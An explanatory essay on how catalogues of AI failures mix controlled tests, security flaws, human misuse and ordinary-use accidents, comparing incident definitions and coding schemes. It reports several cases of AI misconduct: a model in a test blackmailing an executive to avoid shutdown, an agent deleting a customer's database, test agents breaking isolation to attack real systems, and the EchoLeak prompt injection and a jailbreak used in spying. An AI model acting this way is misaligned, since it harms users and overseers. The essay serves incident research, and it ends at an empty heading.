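# How to separate controlled evaluations, security vulnerabilities and human misuse when cataloguing AI failures

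## What catalogues of AI failures collect, and why unlike events end up together

A catalogue of AI failures records things that went wrong with AI systems, or could have. Some catalogues are public databases with editors and written rules. Others are a page of examples on a website, or a paragraph of links in an article. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project from which other lists borrow, is one of the better known. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by the database's director, McGregor (2026), traces it back to "a humble spreadsheet" of 2018. The project took civil aviation as its model. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, by the database's editors, credits much of the safety of air travel to the industry's habit of archiving its accidents and close calls in a shared database and studying them.

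*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such records, including repairing faulty systems, discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance. Writers also cite the records to support the claim that people are losing control of AI systems. An engineer fixing a fault mostly needs to know what broke, but a record used to argue about control must also show whether the setting was real, whether a person was steering the system, and whether anyone could have stopped what happened.

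### Four entries that look alike

These four short entries are of a kind that often stand side by side:

- In a test, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and blackmails him.
- Researchers find that a single crafted email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak a company's data. They name the flaw EchoLeak.
- A group of spies uses an AI coding tool to break into organisations. Anthropic, the maker of the tool, labels the group GTG-1002.
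- A coding agent from the company Replit deletes a customer's live database in the middle of ordinary work.

The events in these catalogues have little in common except that each involves an AI system and an actual or possible bad outcome, and could make the news.

The blackmail took place in a *controlled evaluation*, a test that researchers or a developer set up to see what a system does under chosen conditions. The executive being blackmailed did not exist. EchoLeak is a *security vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner did not intend. It uses *prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The entry describes a way to steal data, not an actual theft. The spying campaign is *deliberate misuse*, harm done by a person who directs an AI system towards a harmful aim. The deleted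 database is a *failure in ordinary use*, an unwanted action by a deployed system with no attacker, harmful instruction or test involved.

A quick way to tell these events apart is to ask who wanted the bad outcome. In the spying campaign, the users did. With EchoLeak, it would be an outsider acting against the wishes of both the user and the owner. Nobody wanted the database deleted. In the blackmail test, the experimenters wanted to find out whether the model would make the threat, and such tests are partly about whether a model can sensibly be said to want anything.

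McGregor sorts the field in much the same way, into security cases (where the AI system is the target), misuse (intentional harm) and accidents (unintentional harm). He has no separate category for tests because his database mostly excludes them. He also notes that the categories can overlap. If a company hosts a model behind guardrails, a person who gets it to fulfil a request it should refuse has both misused the model and defeated the company's security. The current editors' handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), accordingly treats misuse, failure and security as "analytical aids rather than mutually exclusive record types". That seems right, because an entry can belong to more than one category, and the cataloguer's task is to record which ones and why.

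### Who lets in what

Whether the four entries appear in the same catalogue depends on its inclusion criteria, which differ a good deal between catalogues.

The AIID defines an *incident*, in short, as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not settle the facts themselves. Atherton and McGregor add two working tests. An event stays out if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The event must also have caused an adverse consequence beyond ordinary annoyance, so a chatbot outage does not qualify just because it irritates thousands of people.

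Risks that have not yet turned into events go into a second class, the *issue*. The class dates from December 2022, when submissions that did not meet the incident rule had piled up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) uses the example of a news story about small changes to street signs that completely fool image-recognition software, which was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. The October 2026 handbook applies the same reasoning to tests. Model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use are presumed not to be incidents, as are proof-of-concept attacks that led to no harm or credible near harm outside the demonstration. Editors may depart from these presumptions when a source documents a concrete event that meets the criteria above. The spying campaign and the deleted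 database are therefore incidents, EchoLeak is an issue because it is a flaw without a known victim, and the blackmail is at most an issue.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions often find their way into national rules, mainly distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. This includes harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" explicitly includes intentional misuse, so the definition covers the spies' case. It also covers the database case, because financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property. An AI hazard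 is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. EchoLeak clearly fits this definition. The blackmail test fits only if something similar could plausibly happen outside the test, which is usually the point in dispute when someone cites it.

Organisations differ in how they classify a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while the AIID counts them as incidents, together with completed harms. In aviation, which inspired the AIID, "incident" means a near miss, and an event with deaths or substantial damage is an "accident". Readers who assume that "incident" means the same thing in all these settings will misjudge what the entries contain.

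For an event to count as near harm, the AIID's version of a near miss, something outside the system must also have prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This rule is sensible, since the database would otherwise need a record every time a safeguard worked. But it also excludes most cases in which a built-in safeguard prevented harm, so nobody can use the database to find out how often safeguards work.

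AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) runs the large collection with the loosest criteria for inclusion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that comes to public notice as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and that has caused or might cause harm. Publicity is therefore part of the definition. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, especially requests cases with demonstrable harm, or cases in which a lack of openness about a system fed a controversy or backlash. The repository's origin helps explain these criteria. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, it began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and a public dispute about a test can matter as much to a company's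 reputation as an accident. Under these criteria, even the blackmail story may qualify if it causes enough controversy.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires that harm has occurred. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Such incidents must be reported, and Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for the infrastructure cases, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. A flaw that nobody has exploited cannot meet the definition, and neither can a threat to a fictional man. The spying campaign would meet it if the break-ins led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of data-protection duties. Whether a deleted database counts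 as serious harm to property would depend on how much the owner lost and recovered.

California's law is narrower still, and its definition, unlike the European one, mentions evaluations expressly. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a *critical safety incident* is one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, the numerical weights of a frontier model, with death or bodily injury as the result;
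2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. a death or bodily injury that follows from loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, where this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

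Here, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These incidents include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

None of the four opening entries qualifies. The spying campaign and the database entry fall far below the threshold of harm, and EchoLeak did not touch model weights or injure anyone. The blackmail test is ruled out both because the experimenters built the scenario to see whether such behaviour would appear and because the target was an invented executive, while the law is concerned with deception of the developer. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only to an evaluation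 *designed to elicit this behavior*. It would not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as its programming skill. Sidhu and colleagues report that legislators in New York have since adopted the same definition for their own statute.

The verdicts below apply the wording of each rule to the short descriptions above. They are not rulings by the organisations concerned.

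| Entry | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | EU serious incident | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional test | At most an issue | Hazard, if harm outside the test is plausible | Possible, as a controversy | No | No |
| Email that could leak data | Issue | Hazard | Possible | No | No |
| Spying campaign | Incident | Incident | Yes | If a listed harm followed | No |
| Deleted live database | Incident | Incident | Yes | If the loss was serious | No |

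### Why the entries end up together

One reason, as the table shows, is that definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues divide them into those that require realised harm, which policymakers tend to prefer, and broader ones that include potential harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reported no consensus as of July 2025. A person who compiles a list from several databases therefore combines entries selected under different rules, usually without the labels that went with them. The labels are also easy to lose within a single database. Since 2022, visitors to the AIID have been able to search incidents and issues together, which is useful for research but also places the altered street sign next to the real collision.

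Descriptions of the databases can be imprecise in the same way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, described the AIID in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* as an effort to track "realized harm", but in the next sentence counted more than 1,200 incidents "of harm or near misses". A reader who remembers only the first phrase will think that all of these incidents caused harm.

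The breadth was also deliberate. McGregor describes how the founders of the AIID looked for a title for their spreadsheet. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" did not cover harms that somebody intended. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" did not sound like events. "Catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific. They settled on "incidents" because it did not distinguish between causes. This was a good choice for a project meant to help developers learn from whatever has gone wrong, but it causes problems when someone later uses the collection as evidence on a question that depends on the cause. By 2026 McGregor himself was advising people to specify whether they meant AI security incidents, AI safety incidents or AI misuse incidents.

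Catalogues also draw much of their material from news coverage. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases there, and the AIID and AIAAIC take public submissions that often rest on it. Atherton and McGregor expect their own archive to overrepresent spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. A laboratory result about a famous model can be as newsworthy as a real accident, and headlines often omit that it happened in a test.

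Some lists exist to persuade. The website Globaia publishes one called *Already Happening*, which carries the message that "deployment is outpacing the evaluation that should follow it". The compilers chose its 147 entries to illustrate each failure mode with one incident per year, drawing on the AIID, AIAAIC, the OECD monitor, a repository of AI risks at MIT and news reports. They acknowledge that the list is a curated sample and that the rise in documented incidents reflects better reporting as well as wider deployment. But because each failure mode gets only one entry per year, the list can't show how common each failure is. A rise in entries from year to year means that the compilers found examples of more kinds of failure, not necessarily that failures became more frequent.

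A single label fits the lead entry on that page poorly. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another made contact, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Globaia correctly classes this as an incident under the OECD's definition, because real systems were compromised. But it was also a controlled evaluation whose controls failed, it involved security flaws, and no person directed the attack. The label "incident" alone leaves out most of what a reader interested in control would want to know.

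An early coding of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) shows how mixed its contents are. Annotators answered a fixed set of questions about each incident. They judged that 72 were probably accidents and 4 were probably deliberate or expected, while intent was unclear in the other 24. They recorded harm in 41 incidents and near misses in 15. In the remaining 44, they could not tell from the reports they had whether harm had occurred.

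| Question | Answer | Incidents out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable intent | Accident | 72 |
| | Unclear | 24 |
| | Deliberate or expected | 4 |
| Harm | Harm caused | 41 |
| | Near miss | 15 |
| | Unclear | 44 |

These figures are old and may not hold today, but they make it doubtful that "incident" ever meant "a harm that somebody confirmed". They also don't sort events into the four categories. "Accident" covers a failure in ordinary use but could also cover a mishap during a demonstration, and "deliberate" does not distinguish a user who misuses a system from an attacker who subverts one. CSET's later coding scheme partly fixes this. Its annotators answer separate questions in the AI Incident Database about whether an event was a test or demonstration, who ran it, and whether conditions were controlled or operational. CSET also has its own definition of AI harm, which requires that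 an identifiable entity experienced a harm event or harm issue directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. According to a note in the database, not every incident there meets this definition. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covers the whole database, so anyone counting all its incidents by category would have to start from the individual entries.

The size of a catalogue depends on whether one counts incidents or reports. A report is a source document, and several reports can describe one incident. CSET counted about 1,200 incidents in the AIID in 2025, and McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026. Globaia's page gives the AIID's size as "over 5,000" entries, which looks much more like a count of reports. A reader who takes that figure as the number of separate failures may overestimate it by a factor of four.

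### What a claim about loss of control contains

SB 53 lists "loss of control" as one of the four triggers but does not include it among its defined terms. People use the phrase for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of human rule. The claim that people attach to lists of AI failures requires a more precise definition, such as a state in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

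Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to bring some order to the term. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) its staff first compared existing definitions and found them too varied to merge. Some definitions turned on the loss of reliable oversight, others on the absence of any way back; some included failures of current systems, others only those of a future superintelligence. So they turned to scenarios instead. From 130 works they extracted twelve concrete ones and placed them on two scales. *Severity* is the number of people affected and the degree of harm, and *persistence* is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. Three degrees came out of this:

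- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, too small and too easily stopped to reach the economic threshold that the United States government uses for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage or suffering that is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost, but not impossible.
- *Strict loss of control*: the maximally severe and permanent case, which Apollo Research equates with human extinction.

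The deleted database is a Deviation. The blackmail test and EchoLeak are not yet on the scale because they harmed nobody. The spying campaign fits the scale awkwardly because the spies kept a good deal of control over their tool, while the company that had meant to prevent such uses failed to control it. None of the four events comes near the Bounded degree.

One can still argue for counting Deviations as loss of control, because small failures to follow instructions may have the same causes as large ones and are better studied while they do little harm. But this makes the term ambiguous, and a persuasive writer can exploit the ambiguity without saying anything false. "Loss of control is already happening" is true if it means Deviation, but many readers will take it to mean something closer to Strict. Apollo Research warns against conflating the degrees because this invites overreaction to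 minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones. The firmer definition above starts at roughly the same severity as Bounded.

Breaking a claim of that size into parts helps show what an entry contributes to it. Apollo Research distinguishes what is intrinsic to a system (its capabilities and propensities) from what surrounds it (the context of deployment, the *affordances*, or means of action, its environment offers, and the permissions people grant it). Adding the question of persistence gives the claim four parts.

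*Capability* is what the system can do. *Propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. *Opportunity* means that the safeguards, permissions and surroundings allow the harmful action. *Recovery* is whether people could notice the action and undo it in time, and the claim holds only if they could not. This four-part split is a working tool for the analysis below, and no law or database uses it in this form.

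The parts form a chain. For a given system in a given setting, the probability of losing control is

P(loss) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(O | C, T) × P(R | C, T, O),

where C stands for the capability, T for the tendency to use it harmfully, O for the opportunity, and R for the failure of recovery. The upright bar means "given that". With invented figures, if each term were one half, the product would be one sixteenth. Evidence that raises one term does less for the whole than it seems to when one looks at it alone, and if any term is close to zero the others hardly matter.

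The main weakness in an argument from a mixed list is that its evidence comes from different systems in different settings. The blackmail test bears on propensity, in a setting where the experimenters supplied the opportunity and there was no damage to recover from. EchoLeak bears on opportunity, and the spying campaign mostly on capability, since people supplied the aim. The database deletion has some bearing on opportunity and recovery, in one company's product. Together, the four entries touch every part of the claim, so a reader may think the whole claim has been shown, but no single system in the list had all four parts in place at once.

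A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the parts are not independent, because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong propensities might make its own opportunities. Apollo Research describes an "AI-led" path on which advanced systems exploit vulnerabilities to gain more access than their operators intended. Such a system could also work to delay its discovery. The later terms of the product would then rise along with the earlier ones, and evidence about capability and propensity would deserve more weight than the invented halves suggest. How strongly the parts depend on each other is an empirical question. An entry can help answer it only if it records, for the same system, what the system could do, what it did unprompted, what stood in its way and how people regained control.

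## Coding each entry by setting, cause and outcome

If a catalogue allows only one label per entry, EchoLeak could be labelled a "vulnerability", because an outsider could exploit the flaw, or a "research result", because researchers found it and nobody has documented a customer who lost data. Either label omits a fact that readers need to judge the entry, and two cataloguers may well choose different ones.

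Causes are just as hard to reduce to a word. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account. Its scheme borrows the idea of a chain of causes from accident investigation, and includes system factors (how developers built and trained the agent), contextual factors (what the agent met in use) and cognitive errors (where its handling of the task went wrong). EchoLeak involved all three. Microsoft's software around the model filtered neither the malicious text coming in nor the confidential data going out. An attacker could place text in an inbox that the assistant read. The model either failed to tell the hidden command from a real request, or recognised the command as malicious and complied anyway. That difference matters to readers interested in control,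 but the public advisories omit the details that could show which happened.

Majority voting does not reliably establish an event's outcome. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gives each event the most common label among the news articles about it. If two of three articles are classified as reporting a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. The label reflects how most of the articles were classified, which may differ from whether anyone came to harm.

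Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into a related difficulty in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They tried to measure how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users turn to them for support. A language model searched the AIID for such incidents and found twelve full matches for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were composite stories covering many cases, and three were safety tests in which testers had drawn the harmful answers out of the chatbots. The search counted the tests together with the real cases because the answers met the definition of the harm.

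The remedy is to ask separate questions about each entry and keep the answers apart:

1. How did the event come to light, and did it happen in a test or in real use?
2. Who or what caused it?
3. Did a real person or organisation suffer a consequence?

A cataloguer should not infer an entry's setting, cause or outcome from the other two, because a test can hurt a bystander and a real attack can fail. If the sources do not establish one of the three, the right entry is "unknown".

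### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue built along these lines, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Its scope is narrower than the AIID's because every record must involve a mechanism specific to agents, such as the use of a tool or of delegated human authority. The catalogue excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output and disputes over training data. It also excludes most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, if they produce only text. It includes physical machines that act autonomously.

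The team searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers, court records and the press. This produced 602 candidates, many of them duplicates, since one flaw can have an official advisory, a research paper and several news stories. The team linked candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, matched in vendor and date, or had similar titles, and a curator then reviewed every proposed link. Merging removed 115 candidates and left the 487 records.

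Each event gets one record, however many reports describe it. A campaign that spreads many malicious files also gets one record. A flaw and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. EchoLeak would remain a single record if ten more papers analysed it, but a documented theft that used the flaw would get its own record.

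Harm that stretches over many people or years is harder to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat this as one incident or as one for every family, and cannot say exactly when it began or ended. The AIID's editors have proposed the term *variant* for repeated failures, meaning an event with the same causes and AI systems as a known incident and similar harms. Whichever rule a catalogue adopts, the number of entries will not equal the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, attached an estimated range of harms to each of their twelve matches, for a total of between 10,014 and 110,025.

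To enter the registry, a candidate also needs at least one supporting source that the team retrieved, with a passage copied word for word that establishes the event or the flaw. The team preferred sources close to the event, such as the vendor, the researcher or a court. They marked 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rest on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. They quarantined leads with no retrievable support, 52 at the time of the data freeze, and left them out of all statistics. This seems better than deleting them, since a source may turn up later.

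Under the evidence rule, a quotation shows that a source made a claim, but Kumar and colleagues are clear that it does not prove the claim. Enkrypt AI's public website, the *Agent Incident Registry*, describes the collection as "a verified registry", where "verified" is best read as meaning only that a source made each claim.

### Harm by route of disclosure

Each record belongs to one of four disclosure classes. *In the wild* means that someone observed an actual attack or attempt. A *safety failure* is one that no adversary triggered. A *responsible disclosure* is a report of a flaw or a concrete threat in a shipped product. A *research demonstration* is a result that researchers produced themselves.

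A separate field holds the outcome. Harm counts as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence, so an attack that works on a live product without affecting anyone is coded as demonstrated. Kumar and colleagues code EchoLeak as demonstrated for this reason, even though the paper they cite for it has "real-world" in its title.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm | Share |
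|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% in the bottom row is tempting to quote, as if it were the chance that something goes badly wrong with an agent. But it is an average of four very different shares, weighted by the number of records in each class:

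(92 + 87 + 2 + 3) / (110 + 92 + 199 + 86) = 184 / 487 ≈ 38%.

The share of records with realised harm can change with the number of flaws security researchers report, even if the systems are no safer or more dangerous. If researchers had reported twice as many flaws, with harm just as rare among them, the registry would have gained 199 records and 2 realised harms, and the share would have fallen to 186 of 686, or 27%. If they had reported none, it would have been 182 of 288, or 63%.

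Kumar and colleagues do most of their analysis on 336 registry records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. Realised harm occurred in 81 of these (24%). A single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest source websites raises it to 40%.

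*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, also depends on a few publishers. Of the 24 incidents METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a company that publishes its failures will look worse on such a list than one that doesn't.

### Who or what acted

The registry's field for causal role also has four values. The agent acted in 380 records (124 with realised harm). The AI was the target in 69 (29 with realised harm). A person acted on the AI's output in 36 (31 with realised harm). In the remaining 2, someone only got the system to produce a response, and nobody was harmed.

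In 60 of the 184 realised harms, the records show that the agent did not take the harmful action. Citing all 184 as cases of agents doing damage would therefore overstate the number by almost half. The other 124 include agents that were carrying out an attacker's wishes. Counting only safety failures leaves 77, and counting only those that involve generative AI leaves 34.

In those 34 records, about 7% of the registry, a generative agent acted, no adversary triggered the failure and someone suffered a real consequence. These records are the closest to what people usually have in mind when they worry about control. The count doesn't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported or how many agents were running. But it would not be possible to count these records at all in a catalogue with one label per entry.

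### Autonomy and harm

The registry also grades each agent's autonomy by the most independent action it took in the event, not by what its maker advertises. An *assistant* works within a user's request, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. An *approval-gated copilot* needs a person's confirmation before a consequential step. A *semi-autonomous* agent issues commands without approval, but within a task a user gave it, as Replit's did. A *fully autonomous* agent runs continuously in a loop with no person checking each action. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises across these grades, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents.

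Autonomy may make agents dangerous, but the same records also show another difference between the groups. In the table, "field records" are those classed as in the wild or as safety failures, the two classes in which harm is common.

| Autonomy shown | Records | Realised harm | Field records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
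| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The values in the two right-hand columns rise together. Most of the registry's records on assistants report flaws that researchers found by probing them, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents describe events in real-world use. Comparing autonomy grades therefore largely means comparing researchers' findings with real events.

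One way to check is *direct standardisation*, which recalculates each group's share as if every group had the same mix of disclosure classes. Kumar and colleagues did this for the full catalogue, using its overall mix. This removed most of the slope across autonomy levels, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

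This does not show that autonomy is harmless either, because the approval-gated figure rests on three field records. Harm may also affect which events become public, since an autonomous agent that destroys something makes the news but a near miss often does not. A registry of public disclosures cannot isolate the effect of autonomy because it has neither data on similar systems doing similar work with different degrees of autonomy nor a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

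### A gap in tests built around attackers

Catalogues often draw on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Kumar and colleagues applied their fields to one benchmark, InjecAgent, to see what it covers. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material its tools return. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases.

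The registry distinguishes twelve kinds of surface on which an agent can fail, and the InjecAgent cases match three of them: 434 resemble an office assistant, 434 a browser agent and 186 a coding agent. More importantly, every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, while none of the registry's 92 safety failures does. The documented mechanisms of those failures include destructive commands, unrequested publication and failures in controlling physical machines, so an agent could pass all 1,054 InjecAgent cases and still delete a customer's database during ordinary work.

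InjecAgent does not cover spontaneous failures because it was built to test prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues note that AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, does not cover them either. They suggest testing for spontaneous failures by varying an agent's workload, starting conditions, permissions and means of recovery, without any hostile text. Catalogue entries drawn from attack tests may contain no evidence about unprompted behaviour, and readers may wrongly find that gap reassuring.

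### Weak points of the registry

One curator assigned or settled all the original labels. A second person then checked every record with the existing labels in view. This catches omissions and slips, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues are right not to report an agreement score.

They flag 113 records as having debatable agency, meaning that a reasonable coder might give a different answer about who or what acted. These records affect the results only moderately. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm with the labels as they stand, and 32% did when the debatable records are excluded. Assigning all the debatable records so as to make that share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%.

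The empty fields are a more serious problem for questions about control. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487, and information on whether the damage was reversible is too sparse to analyse. So even a careful registry contains almost no systematic data on opportunity and recovery, two of the four parts of a claim about loss of control.

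Kumar and colleagues searched in English and work for a company that sells agent-security products. They disclose their employment as a conflict of interest that could affect both collection and coding. When they froze the data, they had planned a corrections process independent of the company but had not yet set it up. The company has an interest in making agents look insecure, but the team coded 197 of the 199 responsible disclosures as demonstrations only, which suggests that this interest did not drive the coding of those entries.

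### The MIT and CSET schemes

The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes labels from two more general schemes. One is a *causal taxonomy* from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects published descriptions of AI risks. The taxonomy covers *entity* (whether the main cause was AI, a human or something else), *intent* (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and *timing* (whether the risk arose before or after deployment). The AIID's page for the scheme gives labels for 988 incidents.

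| Field | Most common label | Second label | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |

The intent field does not record whose intent it was. In EchoLeak an attacker would want the leak, and in the spying campaign the users wanted the break-ins. A coder could reasonably enter both as human, intentional and post-deployment, and the codes would then not distinguish the vulnerability from the misuse. The timing field does not identify tests either, because the scheme counts a product as deployed once end users have it. An experiment on a released model can therefore be "post-deployment", and the 22 pre-deployment incidents are not a count of tests. None of the three fields records whether harm occurred.

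MIT's companion list of risk domains has a heading for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, but the total for the domain that contains it is a poor measure of loss of control. That domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", has 261 incidents on the same page, and 253 of them fall under lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the system did not work well enough. The other four headings have 8 incidents between them.

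CSET sorts incidents by six mechanisms of harm. Intentional harm can come from design (the developer built the system to do harm), from misuse or from attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm can come from AI failures, from failures of human oversight or from *integration*, where a system works as intended but does harm because it doesn't suit its surroundings. An incident can have several mechanisms. The spying campaign would count as both an attack and misuse, since the operators reportedly jailbroke the coding tool and then misused it, according to the entry in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* listing.

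CSET tried the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures. In 48 incidents it could not determine whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose, because outsiders rarely know which model a system contains. Negligence and recklessness fall between intended and unintended harm. CSET treats such borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise, so part of the unintentional total comes from this default.

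The scheme does not separate tests from real events. CSET itself observes that most attacks in the AIID were experimental and caused no real-world harm, yet they share a mechanism with attacks that did cause harm. The "AI failure" code is also very broad, covering errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. It applies to both a biased risk score in a courtroom and an agent that deletes a database against instructions, though only the second is very relevant to control.

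### How far coders agree

People and software often fill in the same field differently. A common measure of their agreement is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) supplies figures for a worked example. Language models labelled incidents by whether they involved overreliance on AI, and one author labelled 100 of them without seeing the models' labels. They agreed on 78, but each answered "yes" 37 times, so the agreement rate expected by chance is 0.37² + 0.63² ≈ 0.534. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.53, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Of the 37 incidents that the models labelled as overreliance,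 the author agreed on 26.

Coders agree more on some questions than on others. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately coded ten incidents from the AIID. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings, and their agreement on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act was 0.56. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports acceptable agreement on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system failed.

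A language model assigns the MIT labels in the AIID after reading the reports on each incident, as Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A second pass rates severity from only a list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. Spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for about a fifth of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

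In the 2026 pilot, four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on every scheme. This is encouraging, but the team tested the models on the same ten incidents it had used to refine the instructions, and human agreement of 0.31 is not hard to match.

Published figures can also change. An earlier page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* placed 35% of incidents in the EU's high-risk tier, while the current page places 26% there. The set of incidents may have changed, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

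The widest gap appears in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares community experts' ranking of security risks with incident records. A single reviewer working blind disagreed with the consensus of several models 75% of the time, but the reviewer's final decisions overrode the models in only 553 of 1,200 incidents (46%). If the 75% applies to the whole set, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. The models may have been right in those cases, or the reviewer may have deferred to their labels after seeing them. The second possibility is a reason to prefer blind coding to the kind of second review that the Agent Incident Registry used.

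Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduce the variation between annotators without removing it. One of the AIID's schemes, a taxonomy of technical failures, allows for this by having annotators mark each cause as *known* or *potential*. They also store the relevant passage and their reasoning so that a later editor can revise the label. For EchoLeak, the missing filter would be a known cause, and the model recognising the command and obeying it would be a potential one. A new catalogue could adopt the same marks, have two people code a sample blind, and publish how far they agreed on each field before discussion.

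### A coding sheet for the four opening entries

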